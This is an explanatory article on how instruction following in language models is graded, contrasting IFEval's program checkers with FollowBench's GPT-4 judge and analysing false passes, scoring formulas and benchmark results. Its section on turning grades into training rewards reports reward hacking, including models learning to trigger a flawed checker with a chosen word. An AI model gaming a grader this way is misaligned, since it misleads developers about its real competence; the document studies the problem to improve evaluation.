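# Programmatically verifiable constraints versus judge-graded instruction following

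## How instruction following is checked

Instruction following is a large language model's ability to produce a response that does what a request asks. Developers measure it to compare models and to train them, and both uses require a way to decide whether a response complied. Developers mainly use two approaches. One tests only requirements that a short computer program can check, such as a word limit. The other splits a request into separate requirements and has a second language model grade each one. The approaches differ in what they cover and in the mistakes they make, and those mistakes matter more when developers use the grades to train a model.

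A parent might ask a chatbot to explain to a seven-year-old, in under 200 words, why the moon seems to change shape. The explanation is the task, and the word limit and the child's age each set a constraint, which is a requirement that an instruction places on the response. The word limit can be checked by counting, and people who agree on what a word is will agree on whether a response meets it. Whether the response suits a seven-year-old is a question of meaning that depends on vocabulary and on what such a child already knows, so two careful readers may disagree. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, formally defines an instruction as a task description and a set of constraints, and a response follows the instruction only if it satisfies every constraint. The task needs a separate grade, because a 150-word response could satisfy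 both constraints and still wrongly attribute the moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses.

### Ratings of the whole response

Human raters or language models often grade such a response as a whole, or compare it with another response and pick the better one. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two widely used chatbot tests, as examples of grading by language models.

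Suppose the answer about the moon gets three points out of five. It may be a good explanation that ran to 260 words, a short one pitched at undergraduates, or the one about the Earth's shadow. A developer would fix each of these faults differently, but the score doesn't show which one occurred. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) objects to overall scores for this reason, and adds that evaluators find it hard to agree when a response meets some parts of an instruction and misses others. With no rule to follow, one rater forgives the extra 60 words and another does not. Pairwise comparison has the same problem, since a preference for response A does not locate the fault in response B. It also scales badly, since comparing every system with every other takes 190 pairings for 20 systems.

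Replacing human raters with a model changes the time and money required, but a single score still covers several separate questions. *CCR-Bench* (2026), in a survey of methods, describes human evaluation as nuanced but slow and expensive, while the reliability of a model's ratings depends on how fair, accurate and consistent that model is.

### Programs and judges

One remedy is to test only verifiable constraints, meaning those that a deterministic program, called the checker, can judge as met or not met from the text of the response. A deterministic program always gives the same verdict on the same text. For the moon request, the checker would split the response at the spaces, count the pieces and compare the count with 200. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark IFEval entirely from such constraints. They considered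 human evaluation slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and were concerned that a model grading other models might be biased or not good enough.

Programmatic tests leave out every constraint that a short program can't check, such as whether a seven-year-old would understand an explanation. A programmer could substitute a readability formula, which scores a text by sentence and word length, but the formula would only approximate the constraint, and meaningless text made of short words and sentences would satisfy it.

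The other remedy, decomposition, keeps the request as the user wrote it and divides the grading. Someone splits the instruction into separate requirements, and a language model, called the judge, answers a question about whether the response meets each one. For example, does the response explain why the moon appears to change shape? Is the explanation correct? Would a seven-year-old know the words? Qin and colleagues built the InFoBench benchmark from instructions split into yes-or-no questions like these.

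A rubric is the list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a rubric with ten criteria for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which is close to something a program could count, and another requires a sense of intrigue and mystery. The rubric labels both as hard rules, so "hard" refers to their priority, not to how easily they can be checked. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, by contrast, a hard constraint is one that code can verify, and a soft constraint is one that needs a judgement of meaning.

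Decomposing an instruction into smaller questions does not make each judgement objective. Whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests is a single yes-or-no question, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people have trouble agreeing on what "helpful" means in that case. Programs and judges can also be used together. The training method in *Replay Failures as Successes* uses programs to check constraints on length and format, and a judge to check constraints on style and coherence.

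### False passes and false fails

A grader of either kind can be wrong in two directions. A false pass is a violated constraint that the grader marks as met. A false fail is a met constraint that the grader marks as violated. Statisticians would call them false positives and false negatives, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, define their rates as conditional probabilities:

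- false-pass rate = P(grader passes the response, given that it should fail)
- false-fail rate = P(grader fails the response, given that it should pass)

Overall accuracy can mislead because the false-pass and false-fail rates have different denominators. If 90% of responses keep to the word limit, a broken checker that passes everything is right 90% of the time, with a false-fail rate of 0% and a false-pass rate of 100%.

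A deterministic checker can still be wrong, and it will make the same error every time. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model writes exactly that sentence but sets it in bold, which places asterisks around the words in the underlying text. A checker that looks for the literal string may then fail a compliant response. The programmer can loosen the checker so that it also tries the response without asterisks, or without its first line in case the model opened with a remark such as "Sure, here it is". But a response that exceeds its word limit may then pass because removing the first line brings it under the limit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loosening reduces false fails and probably adds false passes. The same tradeoff applies to judges, though it is less visible. A lenient judge may pass the eclipse explanation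 because it reads well, while a strict one may reject a correct explanation over a harmless simplification.

What counts as an error also depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. An empty reply has fewer than 200 words, so it is correct to pass it on the word limit, even though it clearly fails the parent's request. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about mathematics, where a right answer that rests on flawed steps is a false pass only if the designer wanted to reward valid reasoning. A test can therefore accept bad responses even when its checker applies the constraint without error.

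### Two ways of adding up the grades

Once every constraint has its own verdict, someone has to combine the verdicts into a score. The all-or-nothing score is the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint. The per-constraint score is the share of individual constraints that the responses met, counted over all prompts. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, writes both for a test of *m* prompts with *k* constraints each, where *s* is 1 if the response to prompt *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 otherwise:

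$$\text{all-or-nothing} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{per-constraint} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The product in the all-or-nothing score equals 1 only when every factor is 1, so one failed constraint gives the whole prompt a score of 0. The same failure lowers the per-constraint score by one point out of *mk*.

The share of constraints a model meets can be much higher than the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all the constraints in a five-constraint prompt about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With ten constraints, the figure is about 35%.

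This result assumes that failures on different constraints are independent. Without that assumption, the all-or-nothing score for five constraints could range from 50%, if no two failures fell on the same response, to 90%, if all the failures fell on the same responses. Vasileva tested real models on prompts with up to twelve constraints, each checked by a program, and found an average correlation of +0.067 between failures on two constraints, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Multiplying the pass rates for single constraints therefore gives a fair approximation. The correlation came mostly from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, since a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that refers to that number. *SWE-IF* (2025), a study of instructions about computer code, describes the same multiplicative decline as instructions are added.

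The same responses can score 90% per constraint and 59% when a response must meet all five constraints to count. The all-or-nothing score is closer to the experience of a user who needs all five, while the per-constraint score is more useful to a developer looking for a weak skill. Grading errors compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the constraints that a response has met, and these errors are independent, a perfect response to a five-constraint prompt receives full marks only about 77% of the time.

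### From grader to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Chatbot developers at first took the reward from a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe, replaced that network with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function returns a binary signal for whether the answer matches or the constraint holds. Training on rubrics works the same way, except that a judge provides the reward.

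A popular algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, and gives each response *i* an "advantage", its reward *r* relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - M}{S}$$

Here *M* is the group's mean reward and *S* is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose the model writes four responses to the moon request and the word-limit checker alone sets the reward. Three are decent explanations of 210 to 260 words, and they score 0. The fourth reads "The moon moves" and scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the fourth response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write the useless reply and less likely to write the decent ones. If all four had passed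 or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The formula uses only the rewards, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false passes.

In reward hacking, the measured reward rises without the achievement it was meant to measure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why nothing in the training objective counteracts it. They assume a grader that never fails a correct response, so the expected reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a wrongly accepted one. If training moves correct responses from 40% to 35% of the output and wrongly accepted ones from 10% to 20%, the reward rises from 50% to 55% and the training curve looks healthy. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record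 alone, however complete, because a run in which every accepted response was correct could have produced the same record. Detection requires outside information, such as an audit of some accepted responses.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random grading errors, which occur regardless of what the response contains, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A model cannot learn to trigger random errors, so they mostly weaken the signal. By Gupta and Joshi's formula, a grader with a 10% false-pass rate and a 20% false-fail rate leaves 70% of the difference in expected reward between good and bad responses. However, the model can learn to produce the property that triggers a systematic false pass.

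Egashira and colleagues altered a perfect checker of arithmetic problems so that it also passed any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, kept most of its correct reasoning, and stopped improving at a lower level than it reached with the original checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and almost none of its answers were correct. Such a collapse could occur even when false passes were very rare at the start of training, so a low error rate measured beforehand did not rule it out.

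Graders are usually tested on a fixed set of responses, most of which were not written to fool them. During training, a grader scores responses from a model that changes with every update, in whatever direction the grader has rewarded. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests therefore understate the errors a model can exploit, though they note that no study has yet measured the gap directly during reinforcement learning. Holding back some prompts for a final test does not solve the problem if the same grader scores them. Lambert explains that the model has become better at getting high scores from a grader that measures the wrong thing, on new prompts as well as old ones, rather than memorising its training examples.

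## IFEval: constraints checked by short programs

IFEval (Instruction-Following Evaluation) is a benchmark of 541 English prompts that Zhou and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, released in November 2023. Each prompt has one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types that a short program can check. The team picked types that were easy to verify or common in practice, and sorted them into nine groups.

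| Group | Types | What the constraints ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include or avoid certain words; use a word or a letter a given number of times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in a given language |
| Length | 4 | A number of words, sentences or paragraphs; a given first word in one paragraph |
| Detectable content | 2 | A postscript; placeholders in square brackets, such as [address] |
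| Detectable format | 6 | Bullet points, a title, highlighted passages, marked sections, the data format JSON, or one answer from a fixed list |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering; give two different responses |
| Letter case | 3 | All capitals; all lower case; a number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase; wrap the response in quotation marks |
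| Punctuation | 1 | No commas |

Most constraint types take a number, a word or a phrase, so one type yields many constraints. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the guide to a ready-to-run version of the benchmark, includes a sample prompt for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. Separate programs count the words, look for commas and count the highlighted passages.

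Zhou and colleagues distrusted both human and model graders, partly because an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" gives neither a clear standard. But they acknowledge that very few instructions are completely verifiable, even by a program, because there are always edge cases.

### Writing the prompts

The team made the prompts in four steps. First, they added one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". Random choice produces odd combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so in the second step they used a language model, given a few worked examples, to find and remove illogical prompts. In the third step, a model rephrased each prompt to vary the wording, because otherwise a high score might only mean that a model being tested had learned to recognise one wording. Finally, the team checked and edited every prompt by hand.

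Rephrasing a constraint can cause grading errors because the checker doesn't use the prompt. It uses a separate record of the constraint's type and the number or word to check for. If the rewording changes the meaning slightly, the program checks a constraint the user did not set. The paper lists "at least", "around" and "at most" as wordings for a word count, but the published code can only test for "less than" and "at least". If a prompt allowed at most 100 words and the record held "less than 100", a response of exactly 100 words would fail. "Around 100 words" has no counterpart in the code, so someone had to decide how far from 100 a response could be.

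### Inside three checkers

The checker for keyword frequency takes a word, a number and one of the two comparisons. It counts how often the word appears in the response, ignoring capitals, and compares the count with the number. It also counts matches inside longer words, so it finds "art" three times in "The party will start in the art room".

The checker for forbidden words, by contrast, matches only whole words. Google Research's *instructions test* (2024), a file of small examples with the correct verdict for each checker, confirms that this is deliberate. In one example, "gene" is forbidden and a text containing "Generative" should pass. The checker for required keywords would find "gene" in the same text, so a response about generative models can satisfy both an instruction to include "gene" and an instruction to leave it out. A response containing "genes" would also pass the check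 when only "gene" is forbidden.

IFEval's program counts every unbroken run of letters, digits or underscores as a word, so an apostrophe or a hyphen ends a word. "A well-known writer doesn't agree" has five words if split at the spaces, but IFEval counts seven because "well-known" and "doesn't" each become two. A response with many contractions can therefore exceed a maximum or reach a minimum when it would not by a word processor's count. The program also counts strings that aren't real words. Google's tests include a sentence of scrambled words, such as "tr4nsforms" and "l4ngu4g3", all of which count.

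Sentences are harder to count, since a full stop may end a sentence or belong to an abbreviation. The program uses the English version of Punkt, an existing sentence splitter. Punkt looks for closing punctuation, so a list of ten bullet points without full stops would count as a single sentence. To look for required sentences, the code uses a second splitter, built from handwritten rules with a special case for "Ph.D." The two splitters can therefore produce different sentence counts for the same text.

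The language checker uses a library to guess the main language of a response and passes the response if the guess matches the language the prompt asked for. The constraint allows no other language, but a long answer in Hindi with one English sentence would probably still pass. Some tolerance is sensible for text such as "Desayunamos en McDonald's hoy", which Google's tests expect to pass as Spanish although it contains an English name. If the library cannot identify the language, as with a string of digits, the program logs an error and marks the constraint as met, so a reply of "12345" can pass as Hindi.

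The JSON checker relies less on guesswork because JSON has a formal grammar. It removes the Markdown code fences that chatbots often put around code, then tries to parse the rest. One misplaced comma causes a failure. A response of just "7" passes even if the user wanted a full table of data, because a single number is valid JSON.

Google's tests show that the programmers often made the checks lenient on purpose. A title passes even at the end of the response. A postscript passes even when another sentence follows it, although the constraint asks for it at the end. When the prompt requires one of three fixed answers, "My answer is no" passes even with several extra sentences after it.

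### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval reports every score in two versions. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also runs the checker on edited copies, and passes the constraint if any copy passes. There are three edits:

- delete the asterisks that mark bold and italic text
- delete the first line, which may be an introduction
- delete the last line, which may be a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

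The scoring program can make or skip each edit, which gives 2³ = 8 versions, one of them the untouched response. If *strict* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and *T₁* to *T₈* are the eight combinations of edits, the loose verdict on response *r* and constraint *c* is

$$\text{loose}(r,c)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \text{strict}(T_t(r),\,c)$$

The email that had to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" therefore fails strict scoring if the model puts that line in bold, but passes loose scoring, which removes the asterisks.

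Removing lines can let large violations pass as well as small ones. Suppose a prompt asks for fewer than 200 words and the model writes four paragraphs of 95 words each, 380 in total. The program counts everything up to the next line break as one line, so removing the first and last lines removes two whole paragraphs. The remaining 190 words pass, although the full response was 180 words over the limit. Checks for exact counts have the same weakness. If the prompt asks for exactly four bullet points and the response consists of five, deleting the first line produces a pass.

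The scoring script from Google Research (2024) also applies the edits to each constraint separately. A prompt might require a title, the closing phrase "Any other questions?" and fewer than 200 words. Suppose the response has 202 words, with a three-word title on its first line and the closing phrase on its last. The full text is too long, and deleting either line brings it down to 199 words but removes the title or the phrase. None of the eight versions meets all three constraints, but each constraint passes in at least one version, so the script counts the prompt as a complete success.

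A comment in the script describes the loose score as an upper bound. It can never be lower than the strict score, because the untouched response is one of the eight versions, but it can be lower than the true rate of compliance. For example, a model that italicized the sentence about the cake with underscores instead of asterisks would fail both the strict and loose checks. As a safeguard, the script fails an empty reply on every constraint, including upper limits on length.

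### Scores in 2023 and since

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small version of a Google model. They caution against comparing them directly because the models differ in size.

| Model | All-or-nothing, strict | All-or-nothing, loose | Per-constraint, strict | Per-constraint, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

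Loose scoring changed the result on 13 of the 541 prompts for GPT-4 and on 21 for PaLM 2 S. These totals do not separate compliant responses that the strict checker had wrongly failed from overlong responses that passed only after losing a paragraph. Even if every change was a correction, the scoring method affected these results far less than the choice of model.

These figures are now of historical interest because leading models score near the top of the scale, where IFEval does little to distinguish them. With 541 prompts, the score of a model whose true success rate is 95% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two strong models may be chance. Checker errors also matter more near the top. If a model is marked as failing only 20 prompts and five of those verdicts are wrong, a quarter of its recorded failures are errors in the test. Developers may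 also have trained their models on the same 25 constraint types, a possibility that the later benchmark IFBench examines with new constraints.

High scores may also reflect the choice of constraints. Chatbots often use bullet points, titles and bold text without being asked, so instructions to use them match what the models already tend to do. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, tests instructions that conflict with such habits, such as giving advice on many points without lists or paragraph breaks. On this kind of unconventional formatting, the best model on the English prompts, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, scored 73%, and one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 16%. DeepSeek-V3.1 never complied with prompts that asked for a deliberately wrong answer.

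A judge graded those responses and the tasks were different, so the difference between these scores and IFEval scores doesn't measure the effect of habit. But a short program could easily detect lists and paragraph breaks. IFEval's 25 constraint types include one that requires a set number of bullet points but none that forbids them, so IFEval misses some of what it does because of which types were chosen, not because of the limits of programs.

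### What the programs leave ungraded

One of the paper's examples asks who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer must include a name, a location and a year, and use fewer than 487 words. The model replies with John Gamgee, London and 1876. IFEval checks only the word limit, and the reply passes because the program counts 11 words.

Gamgee did open a refrigerated rink in London in 1876, but IFEval doesn't check whether the answer is correct. "Napoleon, Paris, 1805" would pass, as would "I don't know" or a recipe for soup. It also doesn't check whether the reply has the three parts that the user asked for, although a program could have searched for the labels. A prompt can thus contain constraints that IFEval doesn't grade, and an all-or-nothing score of 100% means only that the response met the constraints on the checker's record.

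In another example, the user wants a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and asks the model to repeat the request before answering. The checker compares the start of the response with the stored request. It does not grade whether the name is funny, which the same paper uses as an example of something a program cannot decide. It also does not detect that the model offered several names when the user asked for one.

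If asked to summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III's life, a model that cannot open the page could invent 300 words about him, leave out the commas and highlight three titles. It would receive full marks because it would have met all three constraints. A high IFEval score is evidence that a model can control the form of its text, but only weak evidence that the text is true, useful or on topic.

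### Other languages and images

Adapting IFEval to another language can require removing prompts as well as translating them. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a paper on training a Finnish language model, translated the prompts with DeepL. Of the 541 prompts, 31 asked for a response in a language other than English. The researchers dropped these because their model handled only English and Finnish, leaving 510.

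When a prompt is translated, the program that grades it may need to change too. Finnish nouns change form depending on their role in the sentence, and sometimes the stem changes as well. For example, *katu* ("street") becomes *kadun* ("of the street"), which a keyword checker searching for "katu" would miss. IFEval's checkers for capital and lower-case letters also test whether the response is in English, so a correct Finnish response would fail unless someone rewrote the checkers.

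The difficulty is greater in languages that do not put spaces between words. IFEval's word counter would treat an unbroken clause of Chinese as one word, so it might count an essay of 1,000 characters as about 100 words. A response could therefore be far too long and still pass a check for maximum word count.

Later benchmarks have therefore added rules for particular languages. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) covers French, Japanese and Spanish, with some constraints that apply to all three and others that are specific to one. The scores of the eight models tested varied widely between languages and between types of constraint. This variation is hard to interpret, because a lower score in Japanese could mean that the model is worse at following instructions in Japanese, that the Japanese constraints are harder, or that their checkers make more mistakes. *MaXIFE*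 (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 1,667 tasks across 23 languages and combines checks by programs with grading by a model, to balance efficiency and accuracy.

In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to Chinese and to prompts that include an image. They found that translating English prompts and keeping the English checkers was not good enough for constraints that depend on language. Their benchmark labels each constraint as suitable for Chinese, English or both. Chinese has no capital letters, for example, so a constraint on letter case applies only to English. Length constraints apply to both, but the English program counts words separated by spaces, while the Chinese program counts characters and treats a run of digits as one unit, so "2026年" ("the year 2026") has a length of two. Sentence counts also follow each language's punctuation.

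The benchmark's team has a model answer each new prompt and keeps the prompt only if the answer passes every checker. This replaces IFEval's search for illogical prompts. It removes prompts with contradictory constraints, because no answer could satisfy them. It also removes reasonable prompts that are too hard for that model, which may make the benchmark easier than intended.

Images add a kind of conflict that a text-only test does not cover. In one group of prompts, the image shows a written task, such as a question to answer, but the user asks the model only to transcribe the text, so a model that answers the question has followed the wrong instruction. The checker compares the response with the text in the image using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It adjusts this number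 for length and passes the response if the result is below 0.1. A few misread letters are therefore acceptable, but an answer to the question almost always fails. A perfect transcription of a short text could also fail if the model introduced it with "The text in the picture reads:", although IFEval's loose scoring was designed to allow that sort of opening line.

For training, Xiao and colleagues also wrote chart prompts with known numerical answers. One program checks whether the response gives the number in the required format, and another compares the number with the correct value. Programs can check whether an answer is true when someone has stored the right answer in advance, but a summary of Raymond III's life or an explanation of the moon for a seven-year-old has no single right answer to store.

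## FollowBench: a judge told how the instruction was built up

In October 2023, a month before IFEval appeared, *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using programs to grade tasks with a stored answer and GPT-4 to judge the rest. The benchmark, revised in 2024, has 820 instructions, made up of 164 requests in five versions each. The versions, called levels, add one constraint at a time, so a developer can see how many constraints a model handles before it fails.

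### The levels

One request starts as "Recommend 5 films to me." Level 1 asks for five Chinese films, and level 2 asks for five Chinese films released before 1990. Each later level keeps the earlier constraints and adds another. The model being tested receives each level as a separate prompt and writes a new answer.

| Category | Instructions | What each level adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 125 | A condition on what the answer contains | Films that are Chinese, then also from before 1990 |
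| Situation | 110 | Background the answer must take into account | Advice on working from home, then for someone with a small child |
| Style | 150 | A tone or manner | How US states got their names, as Shakespeare would write it, then with humour |
| Format | 150 | A layout or length | Why the moon is visible by day, in a table, then with at most 20 words per explanation |
| Example | 200 | Worked examples in a distracting layout | A question to answer in the layout of the matching example |
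| Mixed | 85 | Constraints from different categories | Swap the first and last words of a sentence, then start the response with "###" |

GPT-4 wrote the new constraints for many of the open-ended questions. It rewrote each instruction five times in a row, each time adding one constraint and 10 to 20 words. People selected and corrected the output. Two annotators then checked that each constraint was valid and belonged in its category, and a third settled disagreements.

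A level means different things in different categories. In the example category, the prompt shows five solved questions before a new one. At level 1 the solved questions all share one layout. At level 3 they use three, and the model has to find the layout that matches the new question and copy the form of its answer. The level is the number of layouts, but the program checks only one answer. For some reasoning tasks in the situation category, each level adds another object to a puzzle about the order of objects, which makes the problem longer without adding a separate requirement to grade.

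### Which answers go to the judge

Programs grade the tasks that have a reference answer, such as extracting a name from a document or solving a maths problem, and they run the model's code to see whether it works. GPT-4 grades nearly half of the benchmark, including all the style instructions and most of the format ones.

This division differs from the one between constraints a program can verify and those it can't. One task asks for a place in East Asia mentioned in a document. Finding it requires knowledge of geography, but a program can compare the answer with the stored one. In the question about the moon, GPT-4 has to decide whether each explanation stays within 20 words, although a program could count the words. The benchmark uses a judge for some kinds of constraints that IFEval checks with programs.

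### The judge prompt

The judge's prompt contains the initial instruction, the version at level 1, and every later version up to the level being graded, followed by the model's answer. It then asks the judge to do three things:

1. Identify the constraints that were added.
2. Decide whether the answer meets each one.
3. Write a last line that contains only a list of YES or NO verdicts, one per constraint.

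For the film request at level 2, the judge sees all three versions and can find each constraint by comparing one version with the next. This avoids having to write a separate question for each constraint, which Qin and colleagues did for InFoBench. But because the judge identifies the constraints itself, it can make mistakes in that step as well as in grading.

The prompt covers only what was added to the initial request. The initial request was for five films, so a judge that follows the prompt would give full marks to a list of three Chinese films from the 1980s.

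The paper includes two graded answers to a level-5 instruction, which asks for three domestic animals that are not dogs, weigh less than 100 kg, can swim, have four legs and are hairy. GPT-4 named two breeds of cat and the American mink. The judge, also GPT-4, passed the answer on every constraint, but the last line of its output contained six verdicts for five constraints. The extra verdict did not affect the result because all six were YES. If one had been NO, a program reading the list could not have matched it to a constraint.

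WizardLM-13B, a smaller open model, named cats, rabbits and hamsters. The judge failed it on swimming because hamsters "are not natural swimmers". The instruction said only "can swim", and the judge had accepted GPT-4's Maine Coon cat, which GPT-4 described as able to swim "if necessary". Jiang and colleagues present the two cases as evidence that the judge works, but it seems to have read the instruction more strictly for WizardLM's answer. Two cases can't establish that GPT-4 favours its own answers, but the benchmark ought to test for this because GPT-4 is both the judge and one of the models being judged.

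### Three scores

The hard satisfaction rate is the all-or-nothing score for one level, and the soft satisfaction rate is the per-constraint score. At level 1 they are equal, because there is only one constraint. The third measure, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), is the average number of levels a model passes in a row, starting from level 1:

$$\text{CSL}=\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\prod_{n=1}^{l}S_{i,n}$$

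Here *g* is the number of initial requests, and *S* is 1 if the answer to request *i* at level *n* meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the film request but fails level 3. The product is 1 at levels 1 and 2 and 0 at levels 3 to 5, even though the model passed levels 4 and 5. The five products add up to 2, so the request contributes 2 to the average.

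### Results from 2023

GPT-4's hard satisfaction rate fell from 84.7% at level 1 to 61.9% at level 5. These results describe a model from 2023, and current models would probably do better. The fall was uneven across categories:

| GPT-4, hard satisfaction rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 84.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Situation | 90.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
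| Style | 96.7% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Format | 90.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Example | 87.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Mixed | 60.0% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

The level-5 column averages 62.4%, the overall figure in an earlier version of the paper, and the half-point difference from 61.9% is immaterial here.

GPT-4's average rose by about three points between levels 3 and 4, which is odd if each level is harder than the one before. The mixed category's score rose from 40.0% to 66.7%, and without that category the average falls slightly. Those percentages fit 15 prompts per level, in which case the category gained four more successful answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, a Chinese benchmark of constraints, criticise FollowBench for having so few mixed instructions, which they warn makes the results variable. They count 75, against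 85 in the revised paper. This also affects the overall score, because all six categories have equal weight, whatever their size.

Style scores hardly declined. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, met every style constraint in 86.7% of its level-5 answers, close to GPT-4's 90.0%. Style constraints may be easy to combine, since an answer can be both Shakespearean and funny, but a lenient judge would produce the same numbers. On the example category, which a program grades, the LLaMA model scored zero at every level. It may have had a fixed habit that the program rejected, such as an opening remark. Distracting examples can't explain the zero at level 1, because that level has none.

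GPT-4 passed 3.3 levels in a row on average and GPT-3.5 passed 2.9, while the open models typically passed about two. WizardLM-13B outscored GPT-3.5 by 89.2 to 81.7 on AlpacaEval, which rates whole responses, but passed only 2.2 levels in a row. A model can therefore write answers that graders prefer and still miss more of what the user specified.

Later tests with much longer lists of instructions also found a decline. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that models followed about 96% of instructions when given one at a time. With twenty at once, the share fell to 60% for a Claude Sonnet model and 20% for GPT-5-mini. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, all checked by programs. With 80 or more rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one. FollowBench's five levels cover only the low end of that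 range.

### What 100 graded cases can support

To test the judge, Jiang and colleagues drew 100 random cases from the part of the benchmark that GPT-4 grades, with answers from four models. Three experts decided whether each answer met all the constraints, and their majority verdict was the standard.

| Compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge shown every earlier version, with the expert majority | 88% |
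| Judge not shown the earlier versions, with the expert majority | 79% |
| Judge using a general quality prompt, with the expert majority | 67% |
| Experts with one another | 85% |

With the general prompt, the judge gave a score from 0 to 10, and anything above 5 counted as meeting every constraint. The prompt's 21-point deficit is convincing even with 100 cases, although a different cut-off might have narrowed it. The deficit supports the argument that an overall quality rating is a poor substitute for checking the constraints.

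The evidence for showing the history is weaker. Both prompts were used to grade the same 100 cases, but the percentages alone don't show how many verdicts the history changed. If it changed nine and corrected all of them, the nine-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If it corrected 17 verdicts and made 8 correct ones wrong, the difference would also be nine points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The history plausibly helps, since it shows the judge where each constraint begins and ends.

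Jiang and colleagues also point out that 88% is higher than the experts' agreement with one another. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 88% runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes the experts' 85%. The comparison also favours the judge, because it is measured against the majority of three experts, which is more reliable than any one of them. If 85% is the average agreement between two experts, and the experts are equally accurate and make independent errors, then each is right about 92% of the time and a fourth expert would agree with the majority in about 90% of cases. On those assumptions the judge did about as well as another expert would, which is still a good result.

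The experts gave one verdict for the whole answer, so the test is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on single constraints. If an answer broke the third constraint and the judge blamed the fourth, the judge and the experts still agreed that it failed. The soft satisfaction rate depends on those single verdicts, so it lacks direct validation. The agreement figure also combines false passes with false fails. If the 100 cases were spread evenly, each level would have only 20, too few to tell whether the judge gets worse as the constraints accumulate. Later tests of judges are larger, and one, *IF-RewardBench* (2026), reuses 15 FollowBench instructions.

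The 88% applies to one judge, which Jiang (2025) identifies in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* as GPT-4-Preview-1106. OpenAI shut that model off on March 26, 2026, according to a user's post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Anyone who runs FollowBench today, for example to test whether training on program-checked constraints carries over to other kinds of constraint, needs a different judge, so new scores are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

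### Whether a higher level is harder

A list of Chinese films from before 1990 is also a list of Chinese films, so an answer that satisfies level 2 would also satisfy level 1. But models often failed one version of a request and passed another with more constraints. Jiang and colleagues measured "failure consistency", or how often a model that failed one level also failed the levels above it. It was 64.0% for ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, and only 42.2% for GPT-4.

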